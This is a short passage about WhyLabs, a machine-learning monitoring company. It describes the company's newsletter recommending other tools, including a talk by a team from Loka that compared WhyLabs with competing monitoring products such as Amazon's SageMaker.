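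This generosity did WhyLabs little harm, because most of these tools had different purposes from its own. A company that finds it easier to deploy models will soon have more models to monitor. But in the first newsletter, WhyLabs also recommended a talk in which a team from the company Loka compared WhyLabs with several competing monitoring products, including SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service.
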